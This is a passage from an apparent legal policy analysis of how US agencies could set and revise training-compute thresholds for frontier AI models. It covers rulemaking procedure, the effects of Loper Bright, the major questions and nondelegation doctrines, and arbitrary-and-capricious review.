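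If a court accepts an interim rule, or nobody challenges it, the agency can use it as the basis for a final rule. In *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020), the Supreme Court upheld final rules that had begun as interim ones, because the interim documents contained everything the APA requires in a proposal. An agency could therefore put a new threshold into force at once, take comments on it and replace it with a final rule that is better able to survive a legal challenge. The risk is that a court blocks the interim rule before the final one is ready.

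A direct final rule suits changes that nobody opposes. The agency announces a date when the rule will take effect, but must withdraw the rule if it receives an adverse comment. GAO found 12 major examples between 2013 and 2025. Eleven came from the Energy Department, which has special statutory permission to set certain energy and water efficiency standards this way. None of the 12 drew a reported adverse comment. These cases show that agencies can change important technical numbers quickly when the interested parties agree. Anthropic and David Sacks disagree over 10^25, so a compute threshold would almost certainly attract an objection.

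An agency can issue guidance without notice and comment, but guidance cannot amend a number in a binding rule. Courts can also set guidance aside if the agency treats it as binding, as the appeals court in Washington did with an EPA document on emissions monitoring in *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000). An agency has more freedom to use guidance to relax a rule, for example by announcing that it won't pursue developers below 10^27 FLOP while a revision is under way. It could not use guidance to impose duties on developers outside the existing threshold.

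### Repealing rules without comment

On April 9, 2025, President Trump directed agencies to apply good cause much more broadly when repealing rules that conflict with recent Supreme Court decisions. His memorandum, *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations*, argues that keeping an unlawful regulation in force is "clearly contrary to the public interest" and that public comment is unnecessary where the law requires repeal. Trump (2025) told agencies to prioritize rules that conflict with ten listed decisions, including *Loper Bright*, and to attach a brief statement of why good cause applies.

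OIRA later explained that the policy covers regulations that are "in the agency's current view, facially unlawful". The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *OIRA Urges Agencies to Invoke APA Good-Cause Exception for Unlawful Rules* quotes this guidance and criticises it, even though the foundation generally favours deregulation. It calls the exception an "alluring shortcut" that agencies should use only in the rarest cases. Bloomberg Tax's *Loper Bright Doesn’t Allow Abuse of the ‘Good Cause’ Exception* (2025) predicts that the policy's legal problems will outweigh its benefits. A post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog defends the policy on the premise that a regulation is valid only if it falls within a law that Congress passed.

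People often disagree about whether a regulation is unlawful, and public comment is one way to find out, which weakens that defence. In *Consumer Energy Council v. FERC* (1982), the appeals court in Washington rejected a version of that defence from an energy regulator, which argued that it could revoke a rule without comment because the rule had been defective from the start.

No court appears to have ruled yet on the 2025 memorandum's reading of good cause. The older case suggests that agencies will struggle to defend that reading when whether the rule is illegal is open to argument. They should do better when the Supreme Court has already rejected the same rule.

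Even if courts accept the policy, an agency could use it only to delete a compute threshold that it considered unlawful. It would still need the ordinary procedure to set a new number. OIRA may also come to review deregulatory changes faster than others. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The deregulation machine hits bureaucratic resistance* describes a White House budget office memo on streamlining the review of deregulatory actions. This might speed up raising a threshold, which frees some developers from duties, but it would not speed up lowering one.

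### The 2024 Commerce Department proposal

The Commerce Department has tried to write a compute threshold for reporting into a regulation. President Biden assigned it the task in Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, which set a placeholder of 10^26 operations.

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a proposal on September 11, 2024, more than ten months later. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information about industries important to national defence. Companies would have had to notify the bureau every quarter if they had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to do so within six months. They would then have had to answer questions on topics such as cybersecurity and safety test results.

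The bureau kept the order's figure for models but raised the networking speed that helped define a reportable computing cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second.

The comment period lasted 30 days and closed on October 11. President Trump revoked the executive order 101 days later, on January 20, 2025, and on January 23 he told agencies to review everything they had done under it. The department never issued a final rule. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so the bureau could have argued that it still had the authority to continue. But the bureau no longer had instructions to act, and its new leadership answered to a president who had campaigned against the order.

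The whole effort had lasted almost 15 months, which is quick compared with most of GAO's sample. At 3× a year, the right threshold would have changed by a factor of nearly four in that time. But the rule failed because of an election, not because of technical drift. Faster drafting might have saved it only briefly, since Congress or the new administration could still have undone a final rule.

### What public comment is worth

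Public comment gives an agency information it may not be able to get elsewhere. This matters for AI because developers rarely disclose their training compute. A developer that objects to a proposed threshold has a reason to reveal how many of its models would be covered, how it counts FLOP, or how much capability it can now get from a smaller training run. Its comments will be self-serving, but its competitors can reply to them.

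Commenting also gives people whom a rule would affect some influence over unelected officials. McGarity, despite his complaints about ossification, told a Senate committee that direct public participation is a "great virtue" of the APA. GAO lists better rules, fair treatment and political accountability among the benefits.

Agencies now explain their rules much more fully than they used to, partly because they have to answer comments. In the Yackees' data, the average final rule from the National Park Service grew from 849 words before 1976 to 4,014 afterwards. A typical rule from 1959 addressed public input in one sentence and didn't say whether any had been received. In 1986 the service wrote nearly 6,000 words summarising and answering comments on a rule about signs and structures in one Washington park.

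Agencies might give comments less weight than this suggests. If courts strike down final rules that stray too far from the proposal, an agency has good reason to settle everything important before proposing a rule. Pierce quotes Wagner and colleagues' conclusion that a rule has to be "essentially in final form" by the time the agency proposes it. Much of the bargaining then happens in the years before the proposal is published, when companies with lobbyists can take part more easily than the public can.

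The protection in court is more certain. A court can strike down a rule just because the agency skipped comment without good cause, even if the number in it is sensible, and the agency then has to start again. At present, a judge who finds such an error can cancel the rule for everyone. Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur* reports that the administration has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the APA allows this. A ruling for the government would make hasty rules less risky, because a successful challenge might then protect only the parties who brought it.

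### Can AI speed up rulemaking?

Agencies have used software to review their regulations since at least 2020, when the Department of Health and Human Services used a language-processing tool to find outdated references and typing errors, and corrected them in one batch. The *Washington Post* reported in July 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency had built an AI tool for a more ambitious task, picking out regulations for repeal, and that the housing department had used it to review more than 1,000 sections in under two weeks. Housing staff said it had misread the law in several places.

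In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Transportation Department planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini. Officials hoped to get from an idea to a draft ready for OIRA in 30 days. The department's rules in GAO's sample took an average of a year and a half to reach the proposal stage. It isn't yet clear whether the new drafts will survive review and litigation, so the actual time saved is unknown.

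AI should also help agencies process comments. Agencies already use software to group identical letters, and language models can sort the rest by argument and draft replies. The Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its 2017 net neutrality proposal, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Officials still have to consider the substance of the real comments, and a court may ask for evidence that they did.

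Even if AI cut the time needed for drafting, cost-benefit analysis and replies to comments to zero, changing a rule would still take between seven and nine months. Two OIRA reviews of average length would take five months, the comment period one or two, and the delay before the rule took effect another one or two. By then, a threshold that ought to change by 3× a year would be off by a factor of about two, and one that ought to change by 4× a year would be off by more.

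OIRA could finish its reviews faster, since they have a maximum length but no minimum. However, much of the time goes to negotiation between departments, and better drafting software would not shorten a lawsuit or settle a disagreement between Commerce and Defense over which developers to cover.

Opponents of a rule will have the same tools as the agency. A trade association that once needed weeks to write a detailed technical objection may now need only an afternoon, and the agency has to answer every material point in it.

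## What did Loper Bright change for agencies that set technical thresholds?

An agency can follow the rulemaking procedure correctly and still lose in court if judges decide that it had no power to set the number it chose. Courts used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). An agency that Congress has told to set a compute threshold can still revise it about as freely as before, but one that relies on vague wording for this power is now in a weaker position.

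### Chevron deference

The old rule came from *Chevron v. NRDC*, a 1984 case about air pollution. Under the Clean Air Act, companies needed a permit to build or modify a "stationary source" of pollution. The EPA let states treat a whole plant, rather than each machine, as one source, so a company could add a polluting machine without a permit if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site.

The Supreme Court sided with the EPA and set out a two-step test for such cases. Judges first used the ordinary tools of interpretation to decide whether Congress had directly addressed the precise question. If it had, they applied its answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, they moved to the second step, where they had to accept the agency's reading if it was permissible, even if they would have read the statute differently.

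This was useful for agencies that needed to keep up with a technology. The EPA had changed its reading of "stationary source" more than once, and the Court still deferred to it. An agency could adopt one reasonable reading, learn from experience and then adopt another.

But *Chevron* had limits. It mostly covered interpretations that an agency had adopted through notice and comment or a formal hearing, so agencies could not count on deference for guidance documents. Courts also made an exception for questions of great economic or political significance, and this exception grew into the major questions doctrine. Agencies sometimes lost disputes over technical definitions too. The D.C. Circuit (2013), the federal appeals court in Washington, found that it owed the Energy Department no deference and refused to let the department regulate decorative fireplaces as "direct heating equipment".

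### What the Supreme Court decided

*Loper Bright* began when fishing companies challenged a federal rule that made herring boats pay for the observers who monitor their catch. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six justices, relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires courts to "decide all relevant questions of law". He rejected the idea that Congress leaves a decision to an agency whenever it writes an ambiguous sentence. Many ambiguities are unintended, he pointed out, and judges routinely resolve them in cases that involve no agency. Roberts wrote that a reading is not permissible "if it is not the best", so courts must now find the single best reading of a statute even when an agency is involved.

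The Supreme Court also held that a statute's meaning is fixed when the legislature enacts it. This makes a threshold harder to revise if it rests only on the agency's interpretation of a phrase. If the agency told a court in 2026 that the best reading of "advanced model" was a model above 10^26 FLOP, it would struggle to argue in 2028 that the same words meant a model above 10^27 FLOP.

Roberts complained that *Chevron* had let agencies change their positions as often as they liked. Vanderbilt Law School's *The Myth of Regulatory Whiplash* describes a study in which Lisa Schultz Bressman and Kevin Stack found that agencies rarely reversed a reading of a statute once a court had upheld it under *Chevron*. Losing this freedom may therefore not affect most agencies much, but a compute threshold is unusual because everyone expects the agency to change it.

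The decision still requires courts to respect a delegation where Congress has made one. Roberts described three ways in which Congress does this:

- It can expressly tell an agency to define a term. For example, companies must report defects in nuclear facilities that could create a "substantial safety hazard", and the statute leaves the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to define that phrase by regulation.
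- It can empower an agency to "fill up the details" of a regulatory scheme, a phrase that comes from an 1825 case.
- It can let an agency regulate under a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable".

Judges decide for themselves whether a statute delegates power in one of these ways. If it does, they check that the agency stayed within that power and gave a reasoned explanation. Setting the number is then a policy choice, which the agency can change later if it explains why.

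Flexible statutory terms also limit an agency's discretion. Revesz cites *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that the EPA had to consider costs before finding it "appropriate and necessary" to regulate power plants. An agency authorized to set an "appropriate" compute threshold would probably have to consider what each possible threshold would cost developers.

Earlier decisions that upheld an agency's action under *Chevron* remain good law, and a court's reliance on *Chevron* is not enough reason to overturn one. This protects many older regulations but does little for AI, because Congress has not yet enacted a definition of a frontier model that courts could have interpreted under *Chevron*.

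### The weight an agency's view still carries

Judges may still consider an agency's reading of a statute. The standard comes from *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), in which the Supreme Court said that an agency's view has "power to persuade, if lacking power to control". The view's weight depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how good its reasoning is and whether the agency has been consistent. Roberts added that an agency's view may be especially informative when it rests on facts within the agency's expertise.

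An agency could therefore expect a court to consider its evidence about algorithmic progress. The consistency factor is more of a problem, because an agency that keeps its threshold up to date will change the number repeatedly. It could reduce this problem by publishing a method and applying it every year. The number would then change because the facts had changed, while the agency's reading of the statute stayed the same.

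It is hard to predict how much weight a particular court will give an agency's interpretation. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Courts Wrestling With Agency Leeway After Chevron’s End* (2025) reports that federal appeals courts had begun to diverge on how much weight *Skidmore* requires.

### Justice Kagan's dissent

Justice Elena Kagan, joined by two other justices, argued that Congress would usually want the expert agency to fill a gap in a statute. Her examples included when an alpha amino acid polymer counts as a "protein" under the law on biological drugs, and whether Washington State's western gray squirrels are "distinct" from other western gray squirrels. She thought biologists at the responsible agencies would answer such questions better than judges.

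She then listed the subjects over which judges would gain power and asked, "What rules are going to constrain the development of A.I.?" She expected courts to play "a commanding role" in every area of federal regulation.

Roberts replied that judges had handled technical statutes adequately before *Chevron*, because the parties know the subject and explain it to them, and because they also consider the agency's experience. This is a fair answer for some disputes about AI. After hearing both sides, a judge could decide whether "training compute" includes fine-tuning. But a judge cannot use legal interpretation to decide whether a threshold should be 10^25 or 10^26, because the answer depends on how much risk to accept and at what cost. If Congress leaves that choice open without giving it to anyone, Kagan's worry seems justified.

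Congress can avoid this by explicitly telling an agency to define a term. For that reason, *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* suggests that Kagan probably overstated the decision's significance for AI. A statute that gave the Commerce Department the same instructions as President Biden's executive order would probably give it as much authority after *Loper Bright* as before.

Kagan did not deny that express delegations survive, but she objected that judges would now have to examine each statute to see how much discretion it gives. Justice Antonin Scalia had defended *Chevron* in 1989 partly because it replaced this statute-by-statute inquiry, which he thought caused uncertainty and litigation.

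### The small electric motor case

The Fourth Circuit decided a dispute over a technical threshold in *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. United States Department of Energy* (2011). In 1992 Congress had told the Energy Department to set efficiency standards for small electric motors where the standards were feasible and worthwhile. Under Congress's definition, a small electric motor had to be a "general purpose" motor built in one of the two-digit frame sizes in a 1987 manual from the manufacturers' trade association. The definition contained no horsepower limit.

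The department did not issue its standards until March 2010, and applied them to motors from 0.25 to 3 horsepower. The association sued. Its manual gave ratings for small motors only up to 1 horsepower, and lower for some designs, and the association argued that Congress had adopted those limits along with the manual.

Two of the three judges disagreed. At *Chevron*'s first step, they concluded that the definition did not clearly exclude the larger motors, because Congress had mentioned the manual only in a separate clause about frame size and had written an explicit horsepower range for other motors in the same law. At the second step, they found the department's reading reasonable because manufacturers' own catalogues advertised general purpose motors of up to 3 horsepower in the small frames.

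Judge Dennis Shedd dissented. He thought the manual plainly governed the whole definition, as the department itself had said while writing the rule. He also cited a House committee report that described the law as covering motors of less than 1 horsepower.

The court would have had to throw out the entire rule if the larger motors fell outside the definition, because the department had included them when it calculated the benefits of the standards.

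If the department issued a new rule under a similar definition today, it could argue that its power to set standards implies a power to decide which motors those standards cover. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes this argument as less likely to succeed than the *Chevron* argument was in 2011. If the argument failed, the court would adopt the better of the department's and the association's readings.

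The department might still win. The two judges in the majority wrote that the more reliable signs of meaning "strongly support" its reading, which suggests they might have ruled the same way without *Chevron*. But they declined to call it the only permissible reading. A panel with two judges who agreed with Shedd would rule for the association, so the outcome would depend more on which judges heard the case.

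The Fourth Circuit also declined to decide whether the 1987 edition of the manual controlled, which would be harder to do now. That edition covered only open motors, while later editions classed enclosed motors as general purpose too, and environmental groups wanted the department to regulate both. The court left the question open because *Chevron* required it to leave agencies the "flexibility to respond to changing conditions". After *Loper Bright*, a court that reached the question would have to choose a single best answer, and the department would be bound by it. An AI statute that refers to a particular edition of a benchmark, or of a standard for counting FLOP, could cause the same problem.

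### Three model statutes

Suppose Congress tells the Commerce Department to set a training compute threshold for frontier models and update it every year. *Loper Bright* changes little here because Congress has expressly delegated the decision to the department. If the department lowers the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, it has to show that it considered the evidence and explain why it chose the new number, but it does not have to claim that the meaning of "frontier model" has changed.

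The department could still exceed its power, for example by setting the threshold so high that the law covered no models. Congress would also have to give it the specific task of setting the threshold. According to a panellist quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami*, a general power to issue regulations is not enough for deference, although a power that includes some discretion can be.

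**The law covers equally capable models, but nobody has the job of updating it.** Now suppose the law covers any model expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 FLOP. An early draft of California's SB 1047 had a test like this. In principle, such a test adapts as algorithms improve. If efficiency improves 3× a year, a developer could match that model with about 10^25 FLOP by 2026. At 10× a year, the developer would need only about 10^24 FLOP.

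If an agency chose between these estimates by publishing a binding figure each year, developers could argue that Congress never gave it the power to do so. Under *Chevron*, an agency with general rulemaking power could have replied that the phrase was ambiguous and its figure was reasonable. Now it would have to persuade a court that the statute implicitly delegates this power. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* predicts that challenges to such implied powers will succeed more often than they used to.

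The agency's best response might be to present the figure as a finding of fact. It would argue that the law's meaning is fixed and that it has only measured how much compute now produces the required performance. Courts still owe significant deference to an agency's fact-finding (*After Chevron*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024). But the finding would depend on legal questions that judges would decide for themselves, such as which benchmarks count and how similar the performance must be.

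*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* put the most capable models of its time, in 2024, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP or less, so the 2024 model in this statute's legal test may never have existed. The agency would then have to estimate how well such a model would have performed.

If a court rejected the binding figure, the agency could publish it as guidance. Developers would have some idea of what to expect, but a judge could adopt a different figure in the first enforcement case.

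Suppose a statute lets an agency update the compute threshold and nothing else, but the agency wants to add a capability test, perhaps because a developer has distilled a dangerous model into a much smaller one. The agency would probably lose in court, because a power to change an amount of compute does not naturally include a power to regulate models for some other reason. The test would probably have failed under *Chevron* too, because a court could have found the statute clear at the first step and stopped there.

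The agency could still use capability tests as evidence when setting its threshold. If it found that models trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could help people make biological weapons, it could lower the threshold to that level, but the rule would then also cover harmless models trained with the same amount of compute. To cover a distilled model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the agency would have to lower the threshold so far that it included a great many harmless models.

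If the agency tries the capability test anyway, it should keep the test separate from any change to the threshold. In the motor case, one mistake about coverage would have invalidated the whole rule. Revesz found that agencies under President Biden increasingly explained in their rules which parts could stand if a court struck down the others. An agency that did this might lose the test but keep its new threshold.

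### What lower courts have done since 2024

*Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) examines 91 decisions from the first 14 months after *Loper Bright*. Goodwin and Holm work for the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that generally supports regulation. They counted a decision as an agency win whenever the court agreed with the agency's reading of the statute, even if it struck down the rule for another reason.

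| How the court settled the question | Cases | Agency wins |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier *Chevron* decision controlled | 5 | 5 (100%) |
| The statute was clear | 19 | 4 (21%) |
| The statute gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 (89%) |
| The court chose the best reading of an ambiguous statute | 49 | 27 (55%) |
| **All cases** | **91** | **52 (57%)** |

A 2017 study by Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker found that agencies won about 77% of the time when courts applied *Chevron*, and 56% when they applied *Skidmore*. The overall rate since *Loper Bright* is close to the old rate without *Chevron* deference.

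*Skidmore* seems to have made little difference. Judges looked for the best reading in 49 cases. Agencies won eight of the 15 in which judges used at least one *Skidmore* factor and 19 of the other 34, a slightly higher share. In a few cases judges used the factors against the agency, for example because it had departed from its past practice. An agency that plans to revise its reading regularly could face the same problem.

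The 16 wins out of 18 support the advice to write an express delegation, but they are weaker evidence than they look because the sample is small. Judges may also be more willing to find that a statute gives an agency discretion when they agree with the agency, and to call the statute clear when they don't. Some of the disputed phrases, such as "crime of child abuse", have nothing to do with technical thresholds.

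Comparisons with the *Chevron* years have a related problem, because agencies and their opponents choose which cases to fight partly based on the law at the time. If agencies now issue only rules they are confident of defending, their win rate could stay high while they regulate less. *Deference Realities* (2026), a study of deference that uses about 500,000 published appellate and Supreme Court decisions, starts by working out what researchers can and cannot infer from win rates.

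Government lawyers have described a smaller change. Thomson Reuters quotes Lindsay Clayton, a Justice Department tax litigator, as saying that agency win rates have been "pretty consistent". *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says* (Lucero, January 2026) reports a department lawyer as saying that appeals courts had mostly upheld agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. The department defends agencies in court, so it has an interest in this view, but Goodwin and Holm also found that agencies won a majority of cases.

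People who accept the lower figure disagree about whether it is a problem. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) describes it as a sign that judges are again deciding what the law is and correcting agencies that had exceeded their powers.

These results are less relevant to the existing AI laws, which are all state laws. *Loper Bright* interprets a federal statute and does not bind state courts when they review state agencies. Some states never had their own version of *Chevron*, and others had already abolished it. If California gave an agency the power to revise the state's 10^26 threshold, California law would determine how much courts deferred to the agency's decisions.

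### Does Congress have to write the definitions itself?

On a broad reading of *Loper Bright*, agencies can no longer rely on statutory ambiguity, so Congress must write the definitions it used to leave open. This would be a serious setback for AI, since every revision would require legislation, the slowest procedure.

The narrower view, that careful drafting solves most of the problem, fits the opinion better. Roberts cited statutes that leave definitions to agencies as ordinary examples of what Congress may do, and courts have usually sided with agencies when they found such a delegation. Congress has to write more than it did under *Chevron*, but it can clearly grant the power and let the agency set the number. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) lists both more specific statutes and more express delegations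 among the ways Congress might respond.

Careful drafting has a limit, however, because legislators must guess which part of a definition will become outdated. A power to update only the compute number, which might have seemed generous in 2023, would now leave an agency unable to deal properly with distilled or reasoning models. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* considers a much broader power that would let the agency choose the measure as well as the number. This would give unelected officials more control over whom the law covers, and would be more open to challenge under the major questions and nondelegation doctrines.

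### The effect on speed

*Loper Bright* can slow an agency down even though it adds no step to the rulemaking procedure. An agency that knows courts will not defer to its reading of the statute may spend longer on its legal analysis, choose a less ambitious threshold, or decide not to revise at all. The Congressional Research Service expects that agencies may avoid expansive readings and write explanations that more closely follow how judges interpret statutes. Revesz found that agencies had already begun to discuss the precedents for their rules in more detail, but an agency setting a compute threshold would have few to cite.

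Win rates cannot measure this caution, because courts don't review rules that agencies never issue. An express delegation should reduce the caution but probably would not remove it. Developers could still argue that the agency had exceeded its power or explained its choice badly, and some would probably sue because so much money is at stake.

A lawsuit does not normally suspend a rule, so an agency that wins may face little delay. If the agency loses, the old threshold usually comes back and it has to start again. The Fourth Circuit decided the motor case 17 months after the department published its rule. If the right compute threshold changed by 3× a year, the gap between it and the old one would grow by a further factor of about five in that time.

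## Which other court doctrines limit a revision?

Even if Congress has clearly told an agency to set a compute threshold, a developer can challenge a new figure by arguing that the change is too important to rest on the statute's wording, that the Constitution barred Congress from delegating the decision, or that the agency gave poor reasons. Courts treat these arguments very differently, but they generally give an agency more room to choose a number than to change what the number measures.

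### Major questions

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to exercise a power of great economic or political significance. The Supreme Court first used the name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act required the EPA to base its limits for power plants on the "best system of emission reduction", and the agency had read this as permission to move the electricity industry away from coal. The Court held that the phrase was too vague to authorize such a large power.

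Great significance alone may not trigger the doctrine. Revesz cites two other lawyers, Natasha Brunstein and Donald Goodson, who read the opinion as setting two further conditions. The agency must claim to have discovered an "unheralded power" in an old statute, and that power must transform the agency's authority. If Congress had told an agency to set a compute threshold and keep it up to date, a change from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would meet neither condition.

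A court could still reject a drastic change to a threshold. In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the EPA had tried to extend a permit system to greenhouse gases. The statute required permits for sites that could emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year. For carbon dioxide, that would have covered millions of small sources, including shops and churches, so the EPA raised the threshold for greenhouse gases to 100,000 tons. The Supreme Court rejected the extension as a claim to enormous new power, and said that the agency could not rewrite the statute's numbers to make it manageable. An AI agency with legal power to set the threshold would not be rewriting the statute, but a court might still find that it was claiming enormous new power if it lowered the threshold so far that thousands of ordinary software companies needed a licence.

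*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* gives a harder example, in which Congress creates a licensing system for frontier models and tells the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security to define the "technical conditions" that make a model subject to it, and to update them regularly. The bureau uses a compute threshold for ten years. Then a new kind of AI reaches leading capabilities with little training compute, and the bureau adds a capability test to cover it. The paper warns that a court with deregulatory leanings might reject the test because Congress had not clearly approved a wider licensing system based on less objective criteria.

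The bureau would have good answers, since its statute refers to technical conditions in general and the instruction to update them shows that Congress expected change. But developers could reply that ten years of using compute alone showed what everyone took the phrase to mean. Courts do hold an agency's past restraint against it. In 2000 the Supreme Court stopped the Food and Drug Administration from regulating tobacco, partly because the agency had been telling Congress since 1914 that it had no such power. The bureau could protect itself by putting a capability test in its first rule, even if the test covered no extra models at the time.

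Whether a definition raises a major question also depends on the duties attached to it. Van Arsdale and Frazier (2023), in *Defining “Frontier AI”*, say that defining the term could plausibly be a major question in certain regulatory contexts. A licence that decides whether a company may train its next model is more likely to raise one than a quarterly report.

An agency that relied on an old, general statute would be easier to challenge. A challenger could have called the Commerce Department's 2024 reporting proposal an unheralded use of the Defense Production Act, a long-standing law that doesn't mention AI. But the department had long used the act to survey industries and was asking only for information.

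### How much force the doctrine has left

The justices disagree about what the doctrine is. Justice Neil Gorsuch treats it as a rule that Congress must speak clearly, which can defeat an agency even when the agency has the better reading of the statute. Justice Amy Coney Barrett regards it as common sense about reading words in context. She explained her view in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), which blocked the cancellation of about $430 billion in student debt. The *Summer 2026 Update* by Hickman, Pierce and Walker (2026), a supplement to their administrative law casebook, reprints her example of a parent who tells a babysitter to "make sure the kids have fun". The babysitter should not take this as permission for an overnight trip to an amusement park without other clues, such as park tickets left on the counter. On Barrett's view, a statute that mentioned capability tests even once, as something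 the agency might use, could provide a similar clue.

The Supreme Court justices split over the major questions doctrine in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). Six held that a 1977 emergency law letting the president "regulate" imports did not let Trump impose tariffs. Only three of them, Chief Justice Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett, relied on the doctrine, while the other three reached the same result by ordinary interpretation. Ronald Levin, a law professor at Washington University, sees nothing in Roberts's opinion to suggest that he would have ruled differently without the doctrine. Levin suggests in The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) that the doctrine may matter less in future than it had seemed.

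This may be too optimistic for an agency writing domestic AI rules. The three dissenters thought that the tariff law was clear enough and that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. They did not reject it in other areas, so six justices could still support some version of it.

An AI threshold based on national security has better prospects. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, one of the dissenters, wrote in 2025 that the Court had never applied the doctrine to national security or foreign policy. Roberts refused to exempt tariffs because the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress alone, but he left open how the doctrine applies to other powers that touch foreign affairs. He also refused to exempt emergency laws, so declaring an emergency over AI would not by itself help an agency.

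### Nondelegation

Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress cannot give away its legislative power, so a statute that lets an agency make rules must contain an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. A court should strike down even a clearly worded law that lets an agency regulate any AI model however it likes, because the law gives the agency no guidance.

In practice, almost every statute passes. The Supreme Court has struck down only two on this ground, both in 1935. One let the president ban petroleum shipments but gave no criterion for doing so, and the other let him approve codes of conduct for industries across the economy. Instructions to regulate in the "public interest" and to set "just and reasonable" rates have survived. A Harvard Law Review comment on the Court's latest case, *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025), calls the doctrine "remarkably lax".

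*Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001) is probably the most useful precedent for a compute threshold. Congress had told the EPA to set air quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health". A lower court wanted a criterion for how much pollution was too much, but the Supreme Court held that Congress did not have to supply one. By the same reasoning, Congress could tell an agency to set the threshold needed to protect the public from AI-assisted weapons attacks, and Congress would not have to say how much risk is acceptable.

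Gorsuch has proposed a stricter test. In *Gundy v. United States* (2019), a case about sex-offender registration, he argued in dissent that Congress must make the policy decisions itself. It could then let the executive fill in the details, or make a rule depend on facts the executive finds. He might accept a statute that covered models that give non-experts substantial help in making biological weapons and left an agency to find the amount of compute at which this happens. He would probably reject one that only told the agency to define "frontier model" for a licensing system.

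The Supreme Court kept the old test instead of adopting this one in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research* (2025), with Roberts, Kavanaugh and Barrett all joining the 6–3 majority. Three justices had backed the new test in *Gundy*, where Justice Samuel Alito also wrote that he was willing to revisit the doctrine. Kavanaugh showed interest later that year, so Hickman and colleagues could count five possible votes even before Barrett joined the Court.

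That case concerned the percentage of revenue that telephone companies pay into a fund subsidizing services for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) resets the percentage each quarter, and set it at 25.2% for the first quarter of 2022. The statute contains no rate or cap and requires only that contributions be "sufficient" to support the programs. The challengers wanted a numerical limit. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, replied that a cap of $5 trillion would meet that demand while leaving the agency free to do almost anything.

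The challengers also objected that the law describes the subsidized services as an "evolving level" that the FCC must update as technology advances. Kagan called this instruction "near-inevitable", because a program tied to landlines would have become obsolete long ago. The FCC still had to follow the same criteria, such as whether a service was essential, affordable and widely used. Congress can likewise tell an agency to keep up with AI, as long as the law states a purpose and limits that stay the same.

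The FCC also relied on a private company to estimate the program's costs and add up the telephone companies' revenues. The Supreme Court allowed this because the FCC made the final decisions. An agency could likewise use a private research group's estimates of algorithmic progress, as long as officials could reject them.

Some uncertainty remains because Congress must give more guidance when it grants more power. It can leave the definition of "country elevators", a type of grain store, entirely to an agency, but it has to say more about rules that affect the whole national economy. A definition of frontier models could fall into either group, depending on whether it triggers a short report or a licence. Kavanaugh also worried about delegations to independent agencies, whose heads a president could not freely dismiss. In June 2026 the Court removed most of that concern by overruling the main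 precedent that protected them. State constitutions have their own nondelegation rules, which some state courts enforce more strictly than federal courts do.

### Explaining a new number

Most lawsuits over a revised threshold would probably attack the agency's reasoning. The Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious", and the main test comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The highway safety regulator had required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts, but dropped the requirement after learning that manufacturers planned to rely almost entirely on belts that people could easily detach. The Supreme Court found that the agency had dismissed the safety benefits of automatic belts too quickly. The decision would have failed even if the agency had been right about the belts, because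 it had never considered requiring airbags alone.

An agency that scrapped a compute threshold because distillation had undermined it would risk the same mistake. It would first have to consider the obvious alternatives, such as a lower threshold or an additional test for distilled models.

*FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) governs changes in agency policy. The FCC had begun to penalize broadcasters for isolated swear words that it used to tolerate. The Supreme Court held that an agency must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for the new policy, but does not have to prove it better than the old one. The agency has to explain more if it now contradicts its earlier factual findings, or if people have relied heavily on the old policy.

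A routine update should pass easily, since the agency would be applying the same policy to newer facts. The agency would need a fuller explanation to move from a threshold meant to catch the largest models to one meant to catch every dangerous model. It would also need one for a sudden reduction that covered a company halfway through an expensive training run planned to stay below the old threshold. The agency could weaken companies' objections to a sudden reduction by announcing in advance when it would review the number, or by exempting runs already under way.

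Recent cases differ on how closely judges will examine an agency's reasoning. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court blocked a pollution rule written for 23 states after courts had suspended it in 12 of them. The Court said the EPA had not explained why the same measures would remain cost-effective in the other states. Revesz notes that the agency had offered an explanation, which the majority dismissed. An agency that justified a threshold by its benefits across a dozen developers should therefore explain whether the threshold would still make sense if a court or an exemption removed half of them.

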